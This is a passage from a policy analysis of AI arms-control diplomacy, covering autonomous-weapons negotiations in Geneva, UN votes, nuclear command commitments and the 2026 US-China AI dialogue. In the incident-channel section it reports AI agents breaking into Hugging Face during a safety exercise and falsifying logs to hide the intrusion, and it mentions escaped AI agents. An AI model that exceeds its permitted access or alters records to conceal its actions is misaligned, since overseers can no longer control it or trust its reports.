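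States choose which protocols to join, so Russia or the United States could let the others write one on autonomous weapons and stay out of it. Both have resisted such a protocol anyway. One likely reason is that allies, courts and the public could use its standards to judge even states that had not joined, which would make staying out harder.

### The draft text

Governments met informally until 2016 and then created a group of governmental experts. In 2019 the group's members agreed on eleven guiding principles, including that humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for using them. In 2023 the parties asked the group to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", according to the mandate quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). From 2024 the group's Dutch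 chair circulated a "rolling text" and revised it after each session. It combined a ban on weapons that nobody could use lawfully with limits on the rest, such as what they could target and where and for how long they could operate.

In September 2025 Brazil told the group, on behalf of 42 countries, that the text was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 countries took that view. On 5 September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a version of the text, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), but they left its legal status open.

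Negotiators reached agreement partly by removing obligations. American and Russian delegates spent about fifteen hours amending the draft and removed a requirement that a human check AI-identified military targets before a strike, according to *Росія не зняла заперечень*, a report by the Ukrainian news outlet РБК-Україна. Every party could accept the result, but it no longer included one of the few provisions that would have changed how armies already using AI choose their targets.

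### What the three powers would accept

The American position is based on a 2012 Pentagon directive, revised in 2023, that requires commanders and operators to be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Judgment is a looser standard than control, because a commander can exercise it by deciding when and where to launch a weapon that then finds its own targets. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, the United States argued that autonomous functions could reduce civilian casualties, for instance by making strikes more accurate. In 2023 it proposed draft articles with Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan, Poland and South Korea. The articles would have banned weapons designed to attack civilians and weapons whose effects commanders could not limit as the law requires, both of which humanitarian law already forbids.

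In its papers, Russia argues more bluntly that there are no convincing grounds for new restrictions and that each state should decide for itself how to keep humans in control. It defines an autonomous weapon as an unmanned device, other than ordnance, that carries out missions without any operator involvement. This could exclude drones that destroy themselves on impact, which are among the weapons that worry other governments most. The Insider's *Россия, США и другие военные державы заблокировали разработку обязательного договора ООН* reported that Russia again maintained in November 2026 that existing humanitarian law was enough.

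China sounds much friendlier to a treaty. In April 2018 it called for a short protocol to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not their development. In 2022 it submitted a paper that divided autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. An unacceptable weapon has five features:

1. It is lethal.
2. No human intervenes in its mission or controls it at any point.
3. Nobody can stop it once it has started.
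4. It kills regardless of conditions, circumstances or targets.
5. It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what humans expect.

An acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous, as long as humans can suspend it at any time and it complies with humanitarian law. The paper is not entirely clear whether a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable, but that is the natural reading. If so, China's ban would leave nearly every plausible weapon legal.

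| Weapon | Why it might escape the definition | Banned? |
|---|---|---|
| A ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles | The crew can switch it off, and it attacks only missiles | No |
| A drone that searches an area for radar stations | Its operators can recall it, and it attacks only radars | No |
| The same drone after losing its radio link | It still attacks only radars and does not learn | No |
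| A swarm that uses image recognition to find soldiers, with a stop command | Its operators can stop it, and it looks for particular targets | No |
| A weapon that attacks anyone, cannot be stopped and acquires new abilities | It has all five features | Yes |

The drone without a radio link would be neither acceptable nor unacceptable, because nobody could suspend it. Few armies would want the last weapon in the table, since it might attack its owners, and using it would already be illegal because it attacks indiscriminately. China would therefore give up almost nothing by joining the treaty it describes.

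### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November with a proposal from Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama to start negotiating binding rules. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) tracks the mandate's wording through the week. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but his account is the most detailed. A clear majority initially backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted to finish in one year.

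Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. It wanted to restrict participation by the European Union and non-governmental organisations, and accused the EU of politicising the talks. By Thursday evening delegates had put all the operative parts of the proposal in square brackets, the usual mark of disagreement. "Consider and formulate" was now an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" an alternative to "protocol".

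On Friday afternoon delegates received a proposal for a "framework protocol". Hardly anyone could explain the term, because the convention is already a framework with protocols attached. The majority then conceded in steps, going back to a plain protocol, then accepting an instrument presumed to be a protocol, and then one that only contained "binding and non-binding elements". Under the text as it stood at around two in the morning, states would still "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three the text had "elaborate" in place of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

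Under the final mandate, the expert group has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that the UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and maintained that a binding treaty is still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Both descriptions are reasonable, but the majority mainly gained a deadline, since any party can still refuse a binding text in 2028.

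Løvold blames both Russia and the United States, although by his own account Russia refused the last compromises. Antena 3's Romanian report *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* says diplomats told The Guardian that Russia had obstructed the talks deliberately and in bad faith, while American delegates looked for a consensus. The United States still would not commit to a binding protocol, and it had less need to object while Russia was doing so.

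Antena 3 lists China among the states that supported a new protocol or were open to one, but China, too, could take this position safely when it expected Russia to block the protocol. The consensus rule therefore makes it hard to tell what a government would sign if its vote were decisive. America's allies were divided, or their positions were unclear. Antena 3 describes European and NATO states as generally open to a protocol, yet lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye among those that preferred a non-binding agreement.

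### Votes in the General Assembly

No state can veto a resolution in the UN General Assembly, so a government that dislikes one has to vote against it or abstain. The Assembly's resolutions on military AI are not binding. The First Committee, which deals with disarmament, votes on drafts before the full Assembly does.

| Subject and date | For, against, abstaining | States against |
|---|---|---|
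| Autonomous weapons, First Committee, November 2023 | 164–5–8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
| Autonomous weapons, Assembly, December 2024 | 166–3–15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| Autonomous weapons, Assembly, December 2025 | 164–6–7 | Six, including Russia and the United States |
| Military AI in general, Assembly, 2025 | 167–5–5 | Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
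| AI in nuclear command systems, First Committee, 2025 | 115–8–44 | Eight, including France, Israel, North Korea and Russia |

The United States voted for the 2023 resolution and China abstained. Egypt argued in that debate that an algorithm must never fully control a decision to kill, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. Support has barely changed since. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) passed with 164 votes, and 163 states backed a new resolution in the First Committee in October 2026, which the Red Cross describes as a call to negotiate an instrument.

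The American position changed much more. In the vote on military AI in general, a United Nations summary lists Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia as abstaining, so China neither opposed the resolution nor abstained. The Assembly decided only to hold informal exchanges in Geneva. The United States would have given up nothing by attending them, so its vote probably had more to do with the Trump administration's distrust of international bodies dealing with AI than with any particular limit.

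### Declarations that any state can endorse

The United States published a first version of its own text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, in February 2023 and the final version that November. Endorsing states promise, among other things, to have senior officials oversee important military uses of AI, train the people who use AI systems, test those systems throughout their working lives, and be able to switch off any that behave in unintended ways. The declaration is not binding, and no endorsing state inspects another.

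The Netherlands and South Korea began a parallel series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The summits were open to companies and researchers as well as governments, and each ended with a document that states could choose whether to endorse.

| Document | Endorsing states | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes | Not invited |
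| Political Declaration, November 2023 | 58 by November 2024 | Yes, as author | No | No |
| REAIM blueprint, Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 | Yes | No | No |
| REAIM declaration, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of 85 attending | No | No | No |

China endorsed the most general of these documents and none of the later ones. It gave no detailed public explanation of its decision in Seoul, and its foreign ministry said only that it would remain open and constructive. Its wider objection is clearer from a 2021 paper on military AI, in which it urged states not to seek absolute military advantage through the technology and said it preferred to develop rules through the United Nations. The demand about military advantage is rather like the anti-hegemony clauses of the 1970s. It sounds harmless, but the United States openly sought to keep its technological lead and could not have accepted it without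 seeming to admit a fault. The American text poses a different difficulty for China because most of its measures restate Pentagon policy, and endorsing it would have meant accepting a rival as the author of the standard.

Russia has argued that the Geneva expert group is the best forum and that moving the subject elsewhere would divide the work. Russia also has a veto in Geneva, which it would not have over a declaration.

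The United States, under a different administration, refused to sign in A Coruña, while Britain, Canada, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine signed. Reuters reported that uncertainty over relations between the United States and Europe had made some delegations hesitate. The terms had become more specific since The Hague, but this does not explain the American refusal well, because a year earlier the United States had still been promoting a fairly detailed text of its own.

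### Human control over nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government reported this in its own account of the meeting. They did not sign a joint text, define "control" or agree on a way to check compliance.

The United States had already adopted this policy in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review and joined Britain and France in a similar commitment that year. In 2024 an American official publicly urged China and Russia to follow. China gave up little that anyone can identify, since it had no known plan to let a machine start a nuclear war, but it had not previously made this commitment jointly with the United States.

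China may have been able to accept the Lima statement because its scope is narrow. The first draft of the American declaration in 2023 called for human involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States dropped that sentence from the final version, but similar words reappeared in the Seoul blueprint, which China did not endorse. Two months later Xi agreed to the Lima statement, which covers only the decision itself and leaves out the AI systems that might detect a supposed attack, recommend a response or transmit the order. Under that statement, a president who had ten minutes to act on a false warning from an AI system would still count as controlling the decision.

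Even the narrower promise would be extremely difficult to verify. Inspectors would have to examine the software and procedures of a nuclear command system, and might learn how to disrupt it. Coe and Vaynman describe this trade-off, in which inspection reveals more than whether the other side is cheating, and it would be about as severe here as anywhere. The statement can reassure each side only as far as that side already believes the other does not want to let a computer make the decision.

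In 2025 Mexico sought a broader commitment through the First Committee resolution on nuclear command systems. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* reports a vote of 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions. The full Assembly later called for human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI, which covers much more than the decision to launch.

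Presidents Trump and Xi returned to the subject of human control in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, while delegates in Geneva were still arguing over the word "negotiate". The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes him as saying that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The two versions differ greatly in scope. A rule for major actions would allow a drone to choose its own targets in a battle that a general had ordered, which a rule for all military decisions might forbid.

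The Chinese account is vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a report by the state news agency Xinhua that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". The quoted passage does not mention weapons. The understanding covers military decisions rather than only nuclear ones, but on the public evidence it is less precise than the Lima statement and rests largely on one official's description. Bessent added that the understanding had nothing to do with competition over AI, in which he wanted American laboratories to keep their lead.

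Russia has not joined either statement. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration the same day, which Xinhua published as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). They repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no timetable for it and did not mention AI. Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

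### A treaty without the major powers

Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty will have to pursue it elsewhere. The landmine ban is the usual model. In 1996 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons tightened their rules on mines. They prohibited a few kinds, such as anti-personnel mines that detectors cannot find, but not all anti-personnel mines, so Canada invited willing governments to negotiate separately. Fourteen months later, those governments signed a ban on all anti-personnel mines in Ottawa. The United States had asked for an exception for Korea, where it relied on mines to help defend the South. The other governments refused and prohibited reservations, knowingly choosing a stricter treaty over American membership.

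More than 160 states joined the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, and they destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines. The United States, China and Russia stayed out, but the trade in these mines nearly disappeared, and American forces hardly used them after 1991. Supporters of this model infer that a ban can influence outsiders by making a weapon disreputable. The American case only partly supports this, because the United States stopped exporting the mines in 1992, before the treaty existed, and sent some to Ukraine in 2024.

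After invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia used mines there on a huge scale, and by early 2026 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, had left the treaty banning them. They could give up mines while they thought war unlikely, but not when a neighbour outside the treaty seemed ready to attack. They would face the same pressure to leave a treaty on autonomous weapons, probably sooner, since many armies consider autonomous drones more important than mines. Such a treaty would also be harder to monitor. An inspector can recognise a landmine, but a remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one may differ only in their software.

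The alternative is a weaker text that the powers would sign. The most encouraging precedent is the convention's protocol on blinding lasers, adopted in 1995. The United States, China and Russia all eventually joined it, and it outlawed a weapon before any army had used it widely. But the protocol covers only lasers designed to blind people permanently, and armies kept the lasers they used to measure distances and guide bombs. Autonomous weapons cannot be divided as easily, because the ability to find and attack targets without an operator is what makes them useful.

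A weak treaty could also do harm. If the parties banned only weapons with China's five features, a government could argue that they had accepted all others. China's category of acceptable weapons would support that argument. Drafters could reduce this risk by adding a without-prejudice clause, which would state that the treaty does not make any other weapon lawful. They could also set a fixed date for reviewing the definition, although under the consensus rule one state could block any change.

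States can pursue both courses. The United States, China and Russia all joined the stricter mine rules of 1996 but rejected the ban that other states adopted in 1997. A treaty among the willing would be worth having if its main aim were to protect civilians from the members' own weapons, to stop members from exporting autonomous weapons, or to set a standard for later. It would do much less for countries that want these weapons because a rival has them. In Geneva, over 100 states asked for new law, but if the military producers that preferred a non-binding agreement also stayed out, most members would be promising not to use weapons they do not make.

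The majority can open treaty negotiations before 2028 by a vote in the General Assembly. The Assembly did this in 2016 for the treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined.

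## 2023 to 2026: general AI agreements and the US-China dialogue

Outside the talks on weapons, the United States and China have both accepted several of the same texts on AI since 2023. Both endorsed declarations at summits in Britain and India, and each co-sponsored the other's resolution at the United Nations. None of these texts limits what either country may build, sell or withhold. In September 2026 the two governments agreed on a bilateral dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, though each government uses its own names for the dialogue and the channel.

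### American claims

Both the Biden and Trump administrations have insisted on an American lead in technology. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. President Trump signed an executive order in January 2025 that made it policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". His AI Action Plan, published that July, treated technological dominance as a matter of national security.

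Washington tries to slow China mainly through export controls. It first restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022. According to News' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026), Washington has since stopped Chinese companies from buying some chips through overseas affiliates and from renting computing power in third countries. The Commerce Department issued the latest restrictions on 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen.

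The export controls are more negotiable than the claim to a lead. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China under licence, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government. According to Reuters, the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November 2026 that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy, and that China had ordered few because it was developing its own. Washington is therefore willing to sell some chips, but only under licences it can stop granting. It would lose that freedom if it promised access in a treaty.

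US opposition to global AI regulation is more recent. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI". Trump has since declared opposition to "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Biden's government, by contrast, signed a European convention on AI in 2024. A future president could reverse the policy again, so this opposition is less firmly established than the lead.

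### Chinese claims

China set out most of its claims in the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023. Under the initiative's principles, every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever its size, strength or social system, and companies should respect the sovereignty and laws of the foreign countries they supply with AI. China opposes exclusive groups, technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures, by which it mainly means American export controls. It also supports a new international institution within the United Nations.

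Chinese officials have repeated these positions with little change. According to the Egyptian outlet El Balad, Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that governments should protect every country's right to use technology peacefully and should not stretch the idea of national security or build technological barriers. In Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun calls for the United Nations to have the central role. On 4 December 2026 he called export controls a "technological iron curtain".

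China cares about sovereignty over domestic rules because it regulates what AI systems may tell people. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values", and a treaty with strong protections for free expression would call those rules into question. The United Nations, China's preferred forum, also offers it practical advantages, since many developing countries there share China's complaint about access and no group of American allies can write the rules alone.

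A News reports that Beijing has proposed its own export controls, on Chinese AI tools that are trained with sensitive data and can be used for hacking. A clause letting every state restrict exports for security reasons might therefore suit both Beijing and Washington. But it would leave the American chip controls in place, so China would gain nothing on the issue it complains about most.

The two sets of claims conflict less than they appear to in the speeches. China can have an equal right to develop AI while American companies stay ahead, and each government can regulate its own companies as it likes. The direct conflict is over chips, because the United States protects its lead partly by denying China the chips it needs to catch up.

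### What each government accepted

The table covers the main general texts. Most are political commitments, which no government has to ratify.

| Text and date | Sponsor | Legal force | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Britain | Not binding | Yes | Yes |
| UN resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, March 2024 | United States | Not binding | Yes | Yes, as co-sponsor |
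| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | South Korea and Britain | Not binding | Yes | No |
| UN resolution on AI capacity-building, July 2024 | China | Not binding | Yes, as co-sponsor | Yes |
| Framework Convention on AI, September 2024 | Council of Europe | Binding on states that ratify, once in force | Signed, not ratified | No |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | France and India | Not binding | No | Yes |
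| UN scientific panel and global dialogue, August 2025 | General Assembly | Creates bodies that cannot bind states | Later voted against the panel's members | Yes |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | India | Not binding | Yes | Yes |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, proposed July 2025 | China | Depends on its founding agreement | No | Yes, as proposer |

The Framework Convention on AI needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states. It had not entered into force by early 2026. Switzerland is due to host the next AI summit in 2027.

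The General Assembly created its scientific panel and dialogue on AI without a vote. But when it appointed the panel's forty members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and the United States and Paraguay voted against. The panel can only assess evidence, so the United States was opposing a very mild form of global governance.

The Chinese prime minister, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization and suggested Shanghai as its headquarters. Xi promoted it at the Asia-Pacific summit in South Korea in November 2025, when its membership terms had not yet been settled.

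### Did any text cost a stated claim?

In October 2023 the United States tightened its controls on chip exports to China, and about two weeks later both countries signed the Bletchley Declaration. China could sign because the declaration did not address the controls. The signatories, 28 countries and the European Union, accepted that the most capable models might cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, and promised to cooperate on understanding the risks. They also recognised that their approaches might differ with national circumstances and legal frameworks. That wording let China keep its domestic rules and left the United States free to regulate lightly.

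Six months later in Seoul, China took part in the ministerial meeting but did not join the statement, for reasons that are unclear. In it, the other governments promised to work towards identifying thresholds at which the risks of frontier AI would become severe. This was more specific than anything in the Bletchley Declaration, though still far from a limit.

The closest thing to a real concession is in the Chinese resolution of July 2024, which calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. Read literally, this condemns export controls aimed at one country. The United States co-sponsored the resolution anyway, and in December it extended its controls to more chip-making equipment and to the fast memory that AI chips need. China had co-sponsored the American resolution in March, which did not oblige it to change its domestic rules. Both resolutions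 apply only to non-military AI. Each government probably read the other's resolution in the way that suited it, and neither resolution appointed anyone to settle disputes over interpretation.

Demanding terms do not explain every refusal. The United States refused to endorse the Paris statement, which required nothing specific of it. In his speech there, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. Refusing a mild text was an easy way for the new American administration to announce a change of policy. Britain also refused, but it complained that the text was too vague on global governance and did too little on national security.

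A year later the same administration endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, along with China and more than eighty other countries. The declaration's initiatives were voluntary, and at the summit Kratsios again rejected global governance of AI. The administration's relations with India, the host, may also have mattered. During the summit India joined Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing the supply of chips and minerals. China objects to groups of this kind, but it could still endorse the declaration because Pax Silica was separate from it.

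The Framework Convention on AI is the strongest potential exception, because it would be legally binding. The Biden administration signed it after helping to negotiate terms that protected American interests. Parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, and it does not cover national defence. Each party can choose whether to apply the convention's duties to private companies or address the risks by other measures. Private companies develop nearly all American frontier AI, so the United States could have ratified the convention without constraining them much. The convention also has no provisions on chip exports.

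China would find the convention harder to join. A state that is outside the Council of Europe and took no part in the negotiations can accede only after the convention enters into force, and only if every party consents to inviting it. The Soviet Union faced much the same obstacle when it sought to join NATO in 1954. Even if invited, China would have to accept duties to protect human rights and democratic processes from harmful uses of AI, and these duties would conflict with its claim to decide such matters for itself.

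The Chinese organisation has the reverse problem. Its stated purpose is cooperation and wider access to AI, which need not require the United States to give anything up. But an American government that has announced its rejection of global AI governance would have to join a body that its main rival proposed and would probably host. China refused Brezhnev's plan for Asia partly because the Soviet Union had sponsored it, and Washington has a similar reason to refuse this one. The proposal is also slightly inconsistent with Beijing's own claim that the United Nations should be at the centre, unless the new body works under the United Nations or defers to it.

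So neither power has accepted a text that clearly required it to give up one of its claims. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because governments that negotiate by consensus remove whatever a major power will not sign. Nearly all the remaining texts require little, and none offers much in return, so they cannot show whether either power would make a real concession for something it wanted badly.

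### The agreement of September 2026

The Biden administration had tried a bilateral dialogue before. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024, where the Americans raised China's misuse of AI and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. They did not announce a second round. Biden and Xi issued a statement on nuclear weapons in Lima that November, but it did not set up a continuing process for AI in general.

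The Trump administration took up AI again in its trade talks with China. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism, during the eighth round of economic consultations in the United States. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, reports that Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng chaired it.

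Xi was then on a state visit to Washington, and both governments published results when it ended. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), by the staff of ChinaTechNews.com, quotes the two texts, which differ in only a few words.

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
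| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use it, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But the Chinese government kept the usual term in its own text, as did Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

The two governments use different names for what seems to be the same technology, whereas the four powers in Berlin shared one vague phrase. The difference is probably harmless, and it lets Trump keep his slogan without Beijing having to adopt it. A dispute could still arise because researchers generally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. If an ordinary AI system caused an accident, a government that wanted to stay silent could argue that the American text did not cover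 it.

According to Yeni Şafak, the Chinese commerce ministry counted the September talks as the first dialogue, while the American administration described the November session as the first. This may only be because the administration wanted to present the dialogue as a result of the summit.

The choice of forum matters more, because the officials who run the trade talks also deal with tariffs and access to technology and could trade a concession on AI safety for one on chips. The same link makes the dialogue easy to suspend in a trade dispute. The AI items were part of a larger package that included tariff reductions on $30 billion of goods in each direction. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

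The texts committed neither side to much. *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), from the Greek technology site InfoCom, notes that the White House gave no start date for the communication channel. The White House also did not say which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

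### What happened in November

According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent told an audience in New York on 10 November that he hoped the dialogue would prevent misunderstandings between the two systems, and that he expected the governments to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. He had earlier suggested discussing how to respond to uncontrollable AI agents and how to keep cyber and biological weapons capabilities from non-state actors. Testing before release would go further than a hotline, because it concerns what companies do before anything goes wrong.

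Two days later, *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), an editorial in the state newspaper China Daily, supported the dialogue but accused Washington of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation on AI while restricting high-technology exports to China. On 16 November the United States issued the new rules on remote access to chips. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Xi still met Trump as planned on 19 November and called for closer coordination on AI safety risks.

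Unlike the Soviet Union, which once tied manpower limits to the closing of foreign bases, Beijing did not publicly make relief from the chip controls a condition of talking about AI safety. Both governments kept their positions on chips and continued to discuss AI risks, at least until the presidents met.

United Daily News gave 27 November as the date of the next formal dialogue and said that the two teams had been settling the agenda and participants. Neither government is known to have published a result by early December, and it is unclear whether the session took place. The presidents did discuss AI in November, which either could call an "exchange", but that would be a weak way to meet the September promise. According to VOA, their understanding on military AI did not appear in any written statement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds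 that neither side had explained how the understanding would work, and Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that no method of checking it had been published.

The governments have another opportunity in December, when Trump and Xi are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What the incident channel would have to report

An incident channel is easier to agree on than the rules for what would oblige a government to send a warning through it. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports several views on these rules.

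Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. In July 2026 nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide it. A similar break-in at a Chinese company would have been a trigger by Triolo's standard, but might not have done enough harm to be one by Chan's.

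Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A channel suits accidents better because the country where the accident began usually knows more than its rival, and both gain if the rival does not mistake the accident for an attack. A government that launches a deliberate attack has no reason to report it, and the victim would mostly use the channel to accuse that government. Bessent has already said that people are using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks. Sisson says both leaders would need to hear quickly about any incident that threatened nuclear command systems, whatever its cause.

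Triolo points out that each government must learn of an incident before it can warn the other, so both would need domestic rules requiring the largest AI developers to disclose serious failures. The two sides would also have to agree on how serious an incident must be to require a warning, and assign technical staff to the work. California passed a law in 2025 requiring large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but a national requirement could be awkward for Washington because the Trump administration has been reluctant to impose such rules. Washington could rely on voluntary reports instead, but companies would have reason to delay if the news might reach a foreign rival.

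For China the harder part is probably disclosure. A useful warning about an escaped AI agent would have to describe what the agent can do and how it gets into other systems. American officials would learn something from this about the abilities of a Chinese laboratory, and perhaps about weaknesses in the networks the agent had entered. The United States would run the same risk. Coe and Vaynman's argument about inspections applies here, since a warning can reveal more than the danger it describes. The problem is milder because the sender chooses what to include, whereas an inspector may see things the host wanted to hide.

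### A ceiling or a first step

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the limited results of September may be close to the most that current relations allow. He argues that the United States is ahead in AI but China is near enough to believe it can catch up, so both have a reason to keep competing. He still sees some value in the dialogue, which could help both governments understand the risks and build a little confidence.

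Since 2023, the United States and China have repeatedly agreed on general language about AI without addressing the controls on chips. Earlier channels between them have also failed when relations were tense. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In July 2024, China suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. An AI channel could fail in the same way, although Triolo thinks it could remain useful in tense periods if the two sides protect the sensitive information that passes through it.

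Others want to build on the dialogue. The commentator Gilad Abiri argues in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published by the Chinese business publication Caixin, that the two sides should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. This is close to the exchange on testing that Bessent described, but a shared list of what developers must do would begin to create a common rule, while officials can compare testing methods without changing any company's behaviour.

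The Cold War offers limited encouragement to people who hold this view, because communication agreements came before arms limits but did not make them possible. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in June 1963 and signed a partial nuclear test ban that August. In September 1971 they agreed to notify each other at once of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon, and eight months later they signed SALT I. The partial test ban covered explosions that each side could mostly detect from outside the other's territory, and SALT I depended on satellites for verification. A better telephone line between Washington and Beijing would not let either government check how many chips the other was using to train a model.

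The channel could still make limits easier to negotiate later. To operate it, the two governments would have to agree on definitions, collect information from their companies and employ technical staff who know their counterparts. Negotiators would need all of this for a treaty, and they have very little of it now. Even if McGuire is right about what the presidents could agree on in 2026, he may be wrong about what their officials could build afterwards.

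Whether that happens depends largely on how they define an incident. If each government can decide what to report, neither gives up anything by joining the channel, and either may withhold a warning that would be embarrassing. A duty to report failures in its own country's laboratories would reduce the control each now has over information. American companies would also have to tell their government about such failures, a requirement Washington could impose without conceding anything on chips.

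## 2023 to 2026: proposed treaties to limit frontier AI and what they ask of each side

By late 2026 the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI risks, but neither had offered to limit what its companies train. Private researchers have drafted treaties that would impose such limits. Under the most detailed draft, the two governments would ban new training runs that use more than about a third of the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, and would inspect each other's data centres to enforce the ban. No government has adopted the draft, and the paper acknowledges that the political will does not yet exist, but the terms are specific enough to show what each side would have to give up.

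### Limits on training, chips and research

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. MIRI has long argued that superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people, would probably kill everyone if built with present methods. The agreement would stop anyone from building it until researchers know how to control it, which might take decades. Its thresholds and governing council are the same in a shorter conference version from 2026 and in MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026.

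The draft measures a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it uses. It would ban training a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers would need permission and supervision for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, but not for smaller ones. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP would apply to further training of models that existed before the agreement, because companies have already published many of them and nobody can recall them.

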